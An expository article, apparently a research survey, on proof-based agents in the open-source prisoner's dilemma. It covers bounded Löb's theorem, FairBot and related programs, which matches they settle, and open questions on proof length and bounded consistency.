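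The bounded Löb theorem gives the opposite answer, by the same reasoning as for P_k. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot_k(FairBot_k) = C". A proof of p(k) with at most k symbols would make FairBot_k return C, and S can verify this from the code for all k at once:

⊢ ∀k (□_k p(k) → p(k)).

So S proves p(k) for every k above some k̂. Both players run the same program on the same input, so both cooperate. The regress doesn't prevent this, because the proof uses only the fact that the program cooperates if there is a short enough proof that it does.

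### Why no opponent can exploit it

An opponent exploits FairBot_k if it defects while FairBot_k cooperates. FairBot_k returns C only if it finds a valid proof that the opponent returns C against it. If S is sound, the opponent does then return C, so no opponent can exploit FairBot_k for any k, whatever the opponent's code and computing power.

The argument depends on the proof system S. If S were inconsistent, it would prove that DefectBot cooperates, even though DefectBot always defects, and FairBot_k would find that proof and cooperate once k was large enough. Against opponents that halt, the argument needs only that S is consistent. S can prove what a halting program returns by tracing its steps, so a proof that a defector cooperates would contradict another proof in S.

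An opponent of FairBot_k can therefore get 2, when both cooperate, or 1 or 0, but never 3. Two copies with a large enough k each get this maximum of 2, so they form a program equilibrium. The drawback is that FairBot_k defects against some programs that do cooperate, if their code is too complex for it to find a proof of this within its length limit.

Critch uses this match to challenge causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their choices at the same moment. Neither choice affects the other, so causal reasoning appears to favour printing D and collecting 3. Critch replies that no program can get that outcome against FairBot, because a program that printed D would have different code, which FairBot would have read. This reply is convincing for a designer choosing which program to submit, and a causal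 decision theorist can accept it there, since the submitted code does affect what the opponent does. They can still disagree about how to evaluate the action of a program whose code is already fixed.

### Fair agents with different code

Critch extends the result to programs with different code and different limits. A fixed limit may then be too small for a program even to state that its opponent cooperates. Suppose one FairBot has a limit of 1,000, and its opponent's limit is a number with 2,000 binary digits. The sentence "the opponent cooperates" includes the opponent's code, which contains those digits, so it is too long for the first FairBot to prove.

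Critch therefore gives each agent an allowance, G, that grows with the length of the opponent's code. An agent A_k is G-fair if

⊢ □_{k+G(length of Opp)} [Opp(A_k) = C] → A_k(Opp) = C.

A G-fair agent cooperates if there is a proof, within the enlarged limit, that its opponent cooperates. It may also cooperate for other reasons. CooperateBot, for instance, is G-fair, although anyone can exploit it.

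Under the robust cooperation theorem, any two G-fair agents A and B cooperate with each other once both parameters exceed some threshold r. The theorem requires a function f that grows more slowly than k but fast enough for the bounded Löb theorem, and an increasing G with G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ). If checking a proof takes work linear in its length, f(k) = √k and G(ℓ) = 7·2^(ℓ/2) meet these conditions. The threshold depends on the two agents, so the theorem gives no single limit that works against every fair opponent.

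The agents have separate parameters, m and n, while the bounded Löb theorem allows only one. Critch gets around this by letting p(k) cover all sufficiently large pairs at once:

p(k): for all m > k and n > k, A_m and B_n cooperate with each other.

Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Filling in a particular m and then a particular n gives a proof that A_m and B_n cooperate. By Critch's count, each step at most doubles the proof and adds the digits of the new number, so the result has at most

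4f(k) + 2 lg m + lg n + a constant

symbols. B_n searches up to n plus its allowance for the code of A_m. That code contains m, so it has more than lg m symbols, and the allowance exceeds 6f(m). Since k is below m, 4f(k) + 2 lg m is less than 6f(m) for large m, and lg n plus the constant is less than n. The proof is therefore within B_n's limit, and B_n cooperates. The same calculation works for A_m.

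So for all k above some bound, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. By the bounded Löb theorem, S proves p(k) for all large k. The two programs can be written in different languages by different authors, because the argument requires only that both programs be fair.

### What the argument leaves unstated

In the open problem where Levine asks for internal domination, the requirement that S itself can prove the comparisons of length, he also mentions a "repaired cooperation argument". He doesn't explain in his survey what was wrong with the argument or what the repair is. Critch's 2016 proof uses several conditions that his theorem about fair agents leaves out, including internal domination and a computable f, and Levine might have any of them in mind.

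The proof also assumes that f(k) is at most f(m) whenever k is below m, which may fail if f is not increasing. Critch and colleagues required an increasing f when they restated the bounded Löb theorem in 2022. Another way to fill this gap is to use the fact that k is also below n. Since f grows more slowly than k, the term 4f(k) fits inside n, and the allowance only has to cover the digits of m. A fixed multiple of the length of the opponent's code is then enough for G, whereas Critch's condition with f(k) = √k requires an allowance that grows exponentially with that length.

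The remaining condition is that a single proof must establish fairness for every parameter and opponent. Critch's argument needs this because it applies fairness to all m and n at once inside S, but his definition doesn't specify whether each case may have its own proof.

The theorem would be false if it required only a separate proof of fairness for each case. A counterexample is an agent that first searches for a proof of 0=1, far beyond its usual limit, and defects if it finds one. Otherwise it acts like FairBot_k with the allowance G. If S is consistent, the first search always fails, so the agent satisfies the fairness condition in every case, and S can prove each case by tracing the program. But a proof that the agent cooperates with its copy could be extended by a few symbols to show that the first search finds no contradiction. If that search goes far enough, Slepnev's bounded version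 of Gödel's second theorem rules out such a proof within the agent's usual limit. The agent therefore defects against its copy for every k. FairBot_k avoids this problem because one short argument from its code proves its fairness in all cases.

### From unlimited agents to bounded ones

The idea of cooperation through Löb's theorem came from work on agents with no limit on proof length. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and four others, studies "modal agents", whose behaviour a formula of provability logic can describe. Their formulas alone determine how two such agents act against each other.

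Accounts conflict on whether the results carried over to real programs. A forum account of the 2013–14 work relied on a bounded Löb theorem, but according to a 2021 note on the paper's preprint page, the bounded analogues had yet to be proved. Critch had by then proved the result for fair agents. In his 2016 paper, he treats the bounded case as a question the earlier work left open, and says Christiano's belief that some such result should exist strongly influenced his decision to look for one. He thought it "inevitable" that the other modal agents would have bounded counterparts too. In 2022 he and his co-authors wrote, more cautiously, that it was unclear whether existing results in logic were adequate for all of them.

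### Self-fulfilling cooperation and defection

Critch and colleagues compare FairBot_k with three other programs that have the same limit and a different condition:

| Program | Searches for a proof that | If it finds one | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot_k | the opponent cooperates | C | D |
| CupodBot_k | the opponent defects | D | C |
| CIMCIC_k | if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates | C | D |
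| DIMCID_k | if I cooperate, the opponent defects | D | C |

CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") may cooperate only because its limit on proof length is too low. With k = 10, it cooperates with DefectBot because proving that DefectBot defects takes more than ten symbols, but with k = 10^9 it finds the proof and defects. Because the proof system is sound, CupodBot_k defects only against opponents that defect against it, so it never exploits a cooperator.

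For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though cooperating by default makes CupodBot look more cooperative than FairBot. The derivation is the same as for FairBot, with C and D exchanged. A proof of at most k symbols that CupodBot_k defects against itself would make it defect, so by the bounded Löb theorem such a proof exists. CupodBot_k finds this proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues suggest a parallel with human institutions. Two organisations might cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then opened their records to each other, they could start to defect. The theorems show that this can happen in a model, but they are not evidence that organisations reason this way.

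For large k, CIMCIC cooperates with a copy of itself and with FairBot_k, even though it cooperates only if it can prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's. Let p(k) be the sentence "both cooperate". Adding a few symbols to a proof of p(k) gives a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", since an implication with a true second part is true. If the first proof has at most k/2 symbols, the longer one fits within k. A proof of p(k) within k/2 symbols would therefore make both programs cooperate, so the bounded Löb theorem applies with f(k) = k/2.

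The result extends to agents that are uncertain about the opponent's action. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If their random choices are independent, the bound rises to q².

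Their restatement of the bounded Löb theorem requires f(k) to exceed some multiple of lg k, when it should require f(k) to exceed every multiple. As written, it allows f(k) to be half of lg k, for which the theorem fails. The slip doesn't affect their own results, which use k or k/2.

Critch and colleagues pose ten open problems. Three concern particular matches: FairBot against CupodBot, CupodBot against CIMCIC, and FairBot against DIMCID. Two others are to develop a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths, and to write a program that uses it to report the k each search needs. Another is whether Löb's theorem has a proof that refers directly to itself, without the self-referring sentence ψ. Such a proof might be easier to relate to what the agents do. The remaining four are to implement a working FairBot, develop a bounded version of a modal agent called PrudentBot, find conditions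 under which FairBots change a population, and design an agent for a game with a third, more harmful action.

### Exchanging C and D throughout a proof

Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot_k defects against CupodBot_k and CupodBot_k cooperates, which is the outcome (D, C). A tempting argument for this is that swapping C and D in either program's code gives the other program, so the two ought to take opposite actions. FairBot_k cannot be exploited, which rules out (C, D) and leaves (D, C).

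Both programs call the same proof checker, which doesn't change when C and D are swapped. If the system writes C as 0 and D as 1, proofs about 0 and proofs about 1 can differ in length, so one program might find a proof whose mirror image is too long for the other. Critch and colleagues therefore left the question open.

Duclaux and colleagues solve it by making the proof system symmetric. Their axiom for the two action constants, c_C and c_D, is

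(c_C = 0 and c_D = 1) or (c_C = 1 and c_D = 0).

The axiom doesn't determine which action is 0. The system also includes the axiom with c_C and c_D swapped, so swapping them always turns an axiom into an axiom.

Exchanging the two constants throughout any proof of a sentence φ gives a proof of Tφ, which is φ with the constants exchanged. Each logical step remains valid because the rules of logic treat all constants alike, and the axioms of PA don't change because they contain neither constant. The new proof has exactly as many symbols as the original, so φ has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when Tφ does.

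The exchange must also turn "FairBot_k returns C against CupodBot_k" into "CupodBot_k returns D against FairBot_k". Normally, a sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by its code number, which stays the same when the constants are exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues replace the number with a short recipe for it. The recipe starts from the program's code number or its mirror image's, whichever is smaller, and uses c_C and c_D to specify which action goes in which place. Exchanging the constants therefore turns the recipe for a program into the recipe for its mirror image.

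Whenever a program searches for a proof of φ, its mirror image searches for a proof of Tφ with the same length limit, so either both searches succeed or both fail. Replacing both players in a match with their mirror images therefore flips both actions.

Let a be FairBot_k's action against CupodBot_k, and let b be CupodBot_k's action against FairBot_k. The two bots are mirror images, so swapping cooperation and defection turns each into the other. If we replace both players by their mirror images, CupodBot_k takes FairBot_k's place and must return the opposite of a. But it is still playing against FairBot_k, so it also returns b. Hence b is the opposite of a. Since FairBot_k cannot be exploited, it defects and CupodBot_k cooperates, giving the outcome (D, C).

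This holds for every k because no step requires k to be large. FairBot_k gets 3 and CupodBot_k gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues claim the result only for their own system, so the conjecture remains unproved for systems without this symmetry.

CupodBot_k cooperates and FairBot_k defects, each because its proof search fails. FairBot_k searches for a proof that CupodBot_k cooperates, and CupodBot_k searches for a proof that FairBot_k defects. Both statements are true, and the system can prove them by tracing the two programs, but only in more than k symbols.

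### An exercise with the wrong answer

Critch and colleagues posed DIMCID against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave (C, C) as the answer. CooperateBot never defects, so the statement DIMCID tries to prove, "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", looks plainly false. But Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k, DIMCID_k defects against every program, including CooperateBot.

Let p be "DIMCID_k defects" and q be "the opponent defects". The condition "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" is a logical implication equivalent to "p or q", so DIMCID_k defects exactly when it finds a proof of "p or q". For large k, any proof of p of length at most k/2 can be extended to a proof of "p or q" within DIMCID_k's limit, which makes DIMCID_k defect and so makes p true. The bounded Löb theorem then shows that S proves p for all large k, regardless of q.

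CIMCIC has a similar condition but avoids this problem. A proof that CIMCIC will defect would also prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", because "I cooperate" would be false. CIMCIC would then cooperate, contradicting the proof, so a sound system contains no such proof within CIMCIC's length limit. A proof that DIMCID will defect makes it defect, which is consistent with the proof.

This also settles FairBot against DIMCID. DIMCID_k always defects when k is large, so FairBot_k finds no proof of cooperation and defects too.

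The true mirror image of CIMCIC is DIMDID, which defects if it finds a proof of "if I defect, the opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues include it in a set of twelve programs, and prove these outcomes among others, with the row program's action first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot_k | CupodBot_k | CIMCIC_k | DIMDID_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot_k** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | C, C | undecided |
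| **CupodBot_k** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | undecided | D, D |
| **CIMCIC_k** | C, C | D, D | C, C | undecided | C, C | D, C |
| **DIMDID_k** | C, C | D, D | undecided | D, D | C, D | D, D |

Swapping cooperation and defection turns FairBot into CupodBot and CIMCIC into DIMDID. FairBot and CIMCIC cooperate with each other, so CupodBot and DIMDID defect against each other. CIMCIC against DIMDID gives (D, C), as does FairBot against CupodBot, because the proof system's soundness protects both CIMCIC and FairBot from exploitation.

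Some of these results hold for every k, such as FairBot's defection against DefectBot, which needs only soundness. Those that rely on the bounded Löb theorem hold for k above a threshold that Duclaux and colleagues prove exists but do not calculate. They also do not calculate the threshold for FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot, because they use Gödel's completeness theorem to show that the required proof exists without writing it out.

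Lean has checked the outcomes for 69 of the 78 possible pairs, counting each program against itself. One of these pairs is FairBot_k and DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with every opponent except one it can prove is FairBot_k. For large k, the two defect against each other. In each of the nine unchecked pairs, the outcome depends on whether one program can prove, within its own length limit, something that is true only because the other program's search fails.

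## Can a bounded agent prove that a search has failed?

The nine pairs not yet settled in Lean all depend on whether a program can prove, within its own limit, that some proof search finds nothing. A proof that a bounded search finds nothing is called a failure certificate. PA has one for every failed search, but the obvious one for a search of limit k is a transcript of the whole check, which takes far more than k symbols.

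Certifying that a search succeeded takes fewer symbols than certifying that it failed. If the search finds a proof of n symbols, the certificate has at most E(n) symbols, where E is the proof expansion function, and n may be tiny compared with the limit. For instance, FairBot_k's cooperation with itself has a proof whose length grows only with the number of digits of k. A certificate of failure has to exclude every string up to the limit, so its length depends on k itself.

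A failed search for φ also gives no short proof of anything else. Duclaux and colleagues point out that φ and ¬φ may both lack a proof of at most k symbols. The sentence ¬□_k φ is then true and provable, but its shortest proof may be longer than k symbols.

### AntiBot

One might hope that a cleverer argument always fits within the limit. Duclaux and colleagues rule this out with a program called AntiBot, which does the opposite of what it proves about itself:

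```
def AntiBot_k(opponent):
    for each string s of at most k symbols:
        if s is a valid proof of "AntiBot_k(AntiBot_k) = D":
            return C
    return D
```

Not every failed search of limit k has a certificate of at most k symbols. Suppose AntiBot_k plays a copy of itself and finds a proof that it defects. It then cooperates, so the system has proved a falsehood, which a sound system cannot do. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot_k defects. If a certificate of at most k symbols showed that the search failed, there would be a proof of that length that AntiBot_k defects. But the search covered all proofs of that length and found none, so no such certificate exists.

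So the sentence "AntiBot_k defects" is true, and every proof of it has more than k symbols. The same holds for the actions of FairBot_k and CupodBot_k against each other. An agent that uses the chicken rule has a similar difficulty proving its own action, because it starts its main search only after another search has failed.

AntiBot shows that some certificates are longer than k, but not how much longer or which ones. Both depend on how hard it is for a system to prove that it has no short contradictions.

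### How long is a proof of Con(n)?

The bounded consistency statement Con(n) is the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". The sentence is short because it only needs to include the digits of n. The proof that checks every string is exponentially long in n.

In 1979, Harvey Friedman proved that a theory's own proofs of Con(n) need at least n^ε symbols, where ε is some positive number that depends on the theory. He asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist, meaning proofs no longer than some fixed power of n. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, surveys what followed, including his own papers of 1986 and 1987. For a theory that proves its own bounded consistency, the known limits are:

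| Theory | Length of the shortest proof of Con(n) |
|---|---|
| Any consistent theory with enough arithmetic and easily recognisable axioms | At least n^ε |
| PA, and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory | At most polynomial in n |
| Sequential theories with finitely many axioms | At most polynomial in n |
| The same sequential theories, with the C-rule | At most a multiple of n, and at least a multiple of n/(log n)² |

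A sequential theory is, roughly, one that can code any finite sequence of its objects as a single object. Once a proof has shown that an object with some property exists, the C-rule allows later lines to refer to such an object by a name. This saves symbols because those lines don't have to repeat the property.

AntiBot shows why the lower bound holds. The sentence "AntiBot_k defects" amounts to "this sentence has no proof of at most k symbols", the kind of sentence Pudlák describes in the proof of Friedman's bound. If it did have such a proof, the system could verify that proof in E(k) symbols and conclude from AntiBot's code that AntiBot_k cooperates. Together, the two proofs would give a contradiction of about k + E(k) symbols. There is therefore a short proof that Con(k + E(k)), with a little added to the length for the extra lines, implies that AntiBot_k defects. Since a proof that AntiBot_k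 defects needs more than k symbols, a proof of Con(k + E(k)) needs nearly k symbols or more.

If E is linear, this gives a lower bound that is a fixed fraction of n. If E(k) is k^16, the bound Duclaux and colleagues proved for their own system, the lower bound is only about n^(1/16). Better methods of checking proofs inside the system therefore raise the lower bound.

The upper bounds come from avoiding the need to check strings one by one. A consistent theory of this kind can define truth for its own sentences up to a given complexity, though not for all of them. A proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, so a partial definition of truth covers all of them. The theory then proves that the axioms are true under this definition and that the rules preserve truth. Every line of such a proof is therefore true, so 0=1, which is false, cannot be one of them. The length of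 the definition grows only polynomially with n.

If the polynomial were n³, which is only an illustration, the proof of Con(100) would have a million symbols, whereas the full check has to cover about 10^170 strings. An agent with a limit of 100 symbols would still never find that proof.

### FairBot against CupodTrollBot

CupodTrollBot_k searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is exactly that of CupodBot_k. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. FairBot_k has different code, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot_k cooperates with it for every k. FairBot_k cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot_k cooperates. The outcome, with FairBot_k's action listed first, is (C, C) if such a proof exists and (D, C) if it doesn't.

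Duclaux and colleagues show that a certificate of at most k symbols would also lead to a proof that the system has no contradiction slightly shorter than k. A contradiction proves every sentence, so if the system had one of that length, it could extend it to a k-symbol proof that FairBot_k is CupodBot_k, and CupodTrollBot_k would defect. Adding a few lines to a proof that CupodTrollBot_k cooperates therefore proves that no such contradiction exists. More precisely, if the certificate has at most k symbols, the system proves Con(k − O(log k)) in at most k + O((log k)²) symbols.

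The converse nearly holds. The system can easily prove that FairBot_k and CupodBot_k are different programs. If it also had a k-symbol proof that they are the same, it could prove a contradiction in slightly more than k symbols. So a proof of Con(n), for an n slightly above k, can be turned into the certificate with few extra symbols. The match therefore depends almost entirely on whether the system can prove Con(k) in about k symbols.

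Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem and consider it open. They cite the lower bound n^ε, which allows proofs much shorter than n, but not Pudlák's upper bounds, which allow proofs much longer than n. Even a linear upper bound would not be enough, because the proof could require 3n symbols, too many for an agent with limit n. The argument about AntiBot's certificate doesn't settle the match either, because it concerns Con(k + E(k)), and k + E(k) may be far larger than k.

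The answer may also depend on the notation. A proof of Con(n) that takes 0.9n symbols in one system could take 1.1n in another with less compact formulas. FairBot_k would then cooperate with CupodTrollBot_k in one system and defect in the other, although both systems prove the same theorems.

The problem disappears if FairBot's limit is sufficiently larger than CupodTrollBot's. Suppose Con(n) has proofs of at most n³ symbols. A FairBot with a limit somewhat above k³ then finds the certificate for CupodTrollBot_k, and both cooperate. Pudlák's theorem guarantees a polynomial bound on the length of these proofs in PA. The system of Duclaux and colleagues adds only the two action constants, and replacing them with 0 and 1 turns its proofs into PA proofs of similar length.

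Duclaux and colleagues write proofs as trees, in which an argument that uses a line twice has to derive it twice. Pudlák warns that rewriting an ordinary proof as a tree can make it exponentially longer. But Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, cite a method by Jan Krajíček that keeps the increase polynomial, so a polynomial limit is still enough, though perhaps with a higher exponent.

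### The other undecided pairs

Six more of the nine pairs depend on whether FairBot_k or CIMCIC_k can prove that a search has failed. DBot, for example, simulates its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot_k. To cooperate in return, FairBot_k has to prove that its own search fails in the match against DefectBot. EBot poses the same difficulty, because it defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot. The outcome is undecided when CIMCIC_k plays DBot, EBot, CupodTrollBot_k or DupocTrollBot_k.

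CupodBot_k against CIMCIC_k is more complicated because the outcome depends on whether each of two proofs fits within the length limit. If CIMCIC_k can prove within its limit that its cooperation implies CupodBot_k's, both cooperate. Otherwise CIMCIC_k defects. If CupodBot_k can prove that CIMCIC_k defects, it defects too; if not, it cooperates and is exploited. Critch and colleagues had already narrowed the match to these three outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues show that finding either proof would again yield a proof of Con at about k within about k symbols. The ninth pair, FairBot_k against DIMDID_k, is the mirror image of this one.

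Duclaux and colleagues also tested how much these gaps matter for a population of programs. They simulated 1,000 random starting populations of eight programs, in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Two pairs were undecided, FairBot against DBot and FairBot against EBot. When the researchers assumed that no certificate fits, all 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. When they assumed that the certificates fit, only 959 did, even though two more pairs cooperated, and the other 41 were still defecting at the end.

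### PrudentBot and the stronger system

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could defect and get 3. PrudentBot, one of the modal agents of Bárász, Christiano and their co-authors, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

Even with an unlimited search, PrudentBot's second check would fail in PA when the opponent is FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs the second check in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

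Duclaux and colleagues define a bounded version of PrudentBot that looks for both proofs in the same system, each within k symbols. They work out its actions for large k against fourteen programs, including itself. If no failure certificate fits within the limit, it defects against all fourteen. If the certificates fit, it cooperates with FairBot_k, CIMCIC_k, EBot and its own copy. So whether this PrudentBot ever cooperates with another PrudentBot depends on the bounded consistency problem.

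They say the bounded case differs from the unlimited one because, with limits, "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". This is true of their set-up, where every program searches the same system, but a limit on proof length doesn't itself prevent an agent from using PA+1. Pudlák notes that a theory that proves another theory's consistency has very short proofs of that other theory's bounded consistency. PA+1 has the axiom "for every x, no PA proof of x symbols ends in a contradiction". An agent using PA+1 can therefore prove Con(n) for PA by substituting n for x, which takes a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of log n.

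PrudentBot_k can therefore keep its limit k and move only its second check to PA+1. For large k, the certificate showing that FairBot_k's search against DefectBot fails is well within that limit. A FairBot that searched PA+1 would likewise find a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot_k cooperates with it, as long as CupodTrollBot_k still searches PA.

This PrudentBot also cooperates with its copy. PA+1 can prove, with one proof for all k, that the copy defects against DefectBot, because the copy's first check could succeed only if PA proved a falsehood. For large k, this proof fits within the limit, and PA can verify that it exists. PA can then prove that PrudentBot_k cooperates with its copy if that cooperation has a PA proof of at most k symbols, since both checks would succeed. By the bounded Löb theorem, such a proof exists for large k, so both programs cooperate. CooperateBot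 still fails the second check as long as PA+1 is sound.

The stronger system helps only against opponents that search a weaker one. If CupodTrollBot_k also searched PA+1, FairBot_k would need a proof that PA+1 has no short contradictions, and the same question would arise for PA+1. An agent can use either a larger limit or a stronger system to prove that an opponent's search has failed. It may need a limit that is a power of the opponent's if both search the same system, but if it searches PA+1 and the opponent searches PA, it needs only a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of the number of digits in the opponent's limit.

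### When the opponent has the stronger system

Suppose instead that the agent searches for proofs in PA and its opponent searches for proofs in PA+1. The agent now needs PA proofs that PA+1 has no contradiction of at most n symbols. Pudlák asked in 1986 whether such proofs can have length polynomial in n. He conjectures that they can't, and more generally that if T proves that S is consistent, then S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) for T. If he is right, setting the agent's limit to a fixed power of the opponent's would not always be enough.

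Nobody has proved this conjecture. Freund and Pakhomov explain that a proof would imply that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP, which would settle one of the largest open problems in computer science. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a proof.

A slightly stronger opponent need not cause this difficulty. Freund and Pakhomov study PA with an added "slow consistency" axiom. Under this axiom, a part of PA that grows with x is consistent whenever a certain very fast-growing function has a value at x. PA cannot prove that the function always has a value, so the axiom is weaker than the full consistency of PA, but PA cannot prove the axiom either. They show that PA still has polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) for this stronger theory. Their method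 relies on PA having short proofs that the function has a value at each n. They show that the method fails for the ordinary consistency axiom, so it does not refute Pudlák's conjecture.

Monroe's *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (2023) extends the difficulty from contradictions to every unprovable sentence. The theorem assumes that there is no optimal propositional proof system, which many researchers believe but nobody has proved. An optimal system would be a method of proving the tautologies of propositional logic whose proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other method. Under this assumption, every consistent theory S has a stronger theory T such that, for any sentence φ that T cannot prove, S has no proofs of length polynomial in t that T lacks a proof of φ with at most t symbols.

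The argument is the same one that connects CupodTrollBot to consistency. If T had a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than t symbols, it would also have a t-symbol proof of φ. A certificate that T has no t-symbol proof of φ therefore also certifies that T has no slightly shorter proof of a contradiction. Krajíček and Pudlák had already shown that, under the same assumption, such proofs of a contradiction are hard to rule out, so proofs of φ are hard to rule out too. Pudlák proved the general result independently.

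Such sentences are common. Monroe calls a string random if no program half its length or shorter prints it. Most long strings are random, but a theory can prove only finitely many of them random. Under his assumption, it therefore follows that for a fixed share of all sentences, the search in T fails and S has no polynomial-length proof that it failed.

Monroe's theorem concerns two different theories, but similar difficulties can occur within PA. Ruling out short PA proofs of "PA is inconsistent" means ruling out short contradictions in PA+1, because such a proof would contradict PA+1's extra axiom that PA is consistent. If Pudlák's conjecture holds for PA and PA+1, an agent that searches PA for a proof of "PA is inconsistent" will fail, and PA's proofs that the search failed will outgrow every polynomial in the length limit. The failure of CupodTrollBot_k's search is easier to prove because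 PA has a short refutation of the sentence that CupodTrollBot_k tries to prove. It is then enough for PA to prove that it has no contradictions up to a length slightly above k, which it can do with a proof of polynomial length.

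## How large must the limit be, and could such an agent run?

The bounded Löb theorem implies that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy for every k above some threshold k̂, but it does not give a value for k̂. Anyone who wanted to run FairBot_k would also need to know how long the proof of cooperation is and how much time it takes to find.

The limit, the length of the proof and the number of strings searched can differ greatly. Nobody knows the length of the shortest proof that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy, but suppose it is 120,000 symbols plus 100 for each binary digit of k. FairBot_k cooperates exactly when that length is at most k, so it would start to cooperate at k = 121,700. With k = 10^100, which has 333 binary digits, the proof would have 153,300 symbols, a tiny fraction of the limit. But a program that searches strings in order of length, with an alphabet of 50 symbols, would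 check more than 10^260,000 of them before it reached the proof.

### Why the theorem gives no number

The proof in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* sets its threshold for k in stages. Several times, Critch uses the fact that one function eventually outgrows another and considers only values of k beyond that point, without needing to specify where it is.

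Calculating k̂ requires the proof expansion function E, the constant c in the terms c·lg k, and the length N of the proof that ψ(k) holds for all large k. Whoever writes the proof can choose g(k), the limit inside the self-referring formula ψ(k), and this choice also affects k̂. The table shows the argument's results for f(k) = k with the invented values N = 10,000 and c = 100.

| E(n) | Choice of g(k) | Threshold from the argument |
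|---|---|---|
| 10n | √k | about 164 million |
| 10n | k/22 | about 260,000 |
| n^16 | 16th root of k/2 | about 7×10^72 |

The first two rows concern the same agents and proof system, so they differ only because the theorem was proved differently. FairBot_k may well cooperate at a smaller k than any such proof guarantees.

A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so k must also be at least the length of the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, that sentence contains a formula that defines, in arithmetic, what it means to run a program.

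They don't calculate N, and their Lean code doesn't give its value either, because the code shows that the proof exists without writing it out in the agents' own system.

### How fast does E grow?

The table shows how much depends on E. Critch expected E to be linear for real theorem provers, for two reasons. The first is that compact codes exist. He cites a 2002 paper by Tsai, Chang and Chen for a way to code sequences of integers as numbers in linear space, and an unpublished 2013 manuscript by Paul Tarau for a similar way to code formulas.

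His other reason is that checking a proof is quick. If each line records which earlier lines it uses, a checker only has to compare strings. To check a step from φ and φ → χ to χ, for example, it compares φ with the first half of the implication, which takes time proportional to the length of the lines. Expanding an abbreviation requires the same kind of comparison.

The cited works supply the compact codes, but Critch only sketches the argument about checking, saying that it "seems reasonable to expect" a linear E. Even if the checker is as fast as he says, that doesn't establish a linear E, because E measures the length of a formal proof that the check succeeds, not the time the check takes. A proof that describes n steps of a computation and copies out n symbols of memory at each step has about n² symbols. Recording only what changes at each step would remove most of them, but someone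 would have to show that the system can reason from such a record in proofs of linear length.

Duclaux and colleagues proved the best known bound for a specific system, a polynomial of degree 16, but the true growth may be much slower. Any polynomial E suffices for the bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = k. An exponential E would not, since 2^(c·lg k) is about k^c, which exceeds k whenever c is above 1. A threshold of practical size, however, probably requires a linear E.

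### Levine's open problem

In September 2026, Levine posed a problem about proof length, the first in his survey. Suppose a system S has a proof of □P → P with k symbols. Levine asks for the smallest function of k and the length of P that always bounds the number of symbols in the shortest proof of P. He writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants, for one standard system, would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

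The box in this problem has no limit on proof length, so the problem concerns the ordinary Löb theorem. The usual proof of that theorem suggests a rough answer. The only step that adds much length is the one from a proof of ψ to a proof of □ψ, so the proof of P has roughly k + E(k + r) symbols, where r depends on the length of P. If E is a polynomial, this bound is a polynomial in k. The remaining questions are what the constants are and whether P has a much shorter proof.

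Levine also asks for an explicit k̂ above which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate in a specific system. As a smaller first computation, he suggests writing a bounded proof search for a weak system, giving it two particular agents, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. One could then see whether that k grows polynomially with the length of the agents' code.

Levine used language models to draft open problems and then audit them. While checking this problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's bounded theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on 28 July 2026. Levine doesn't give the new wording, but a change to the hypothesis would fit the artificial limit described earlier, which grows fast enough although PA cannot prove that it does.

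Duclaux and colleagues proved a version of the theorem that avoids this difficulty, but nobody seems to have published an explicit k̂ or the table that Levine suggests.

### The time a search takes

A blind search takes time exponential in the length of the proof it finds, or in the limit k if no proof is short enough. Probably no method does much better on every sentence. A proof of at most k symbols is quick to check, so deciding whether φ has one is in NP when k counts towards the size of the problem. The problem is also NP-complete, so a method that always solved it in polynomial time would show that P equals NP.

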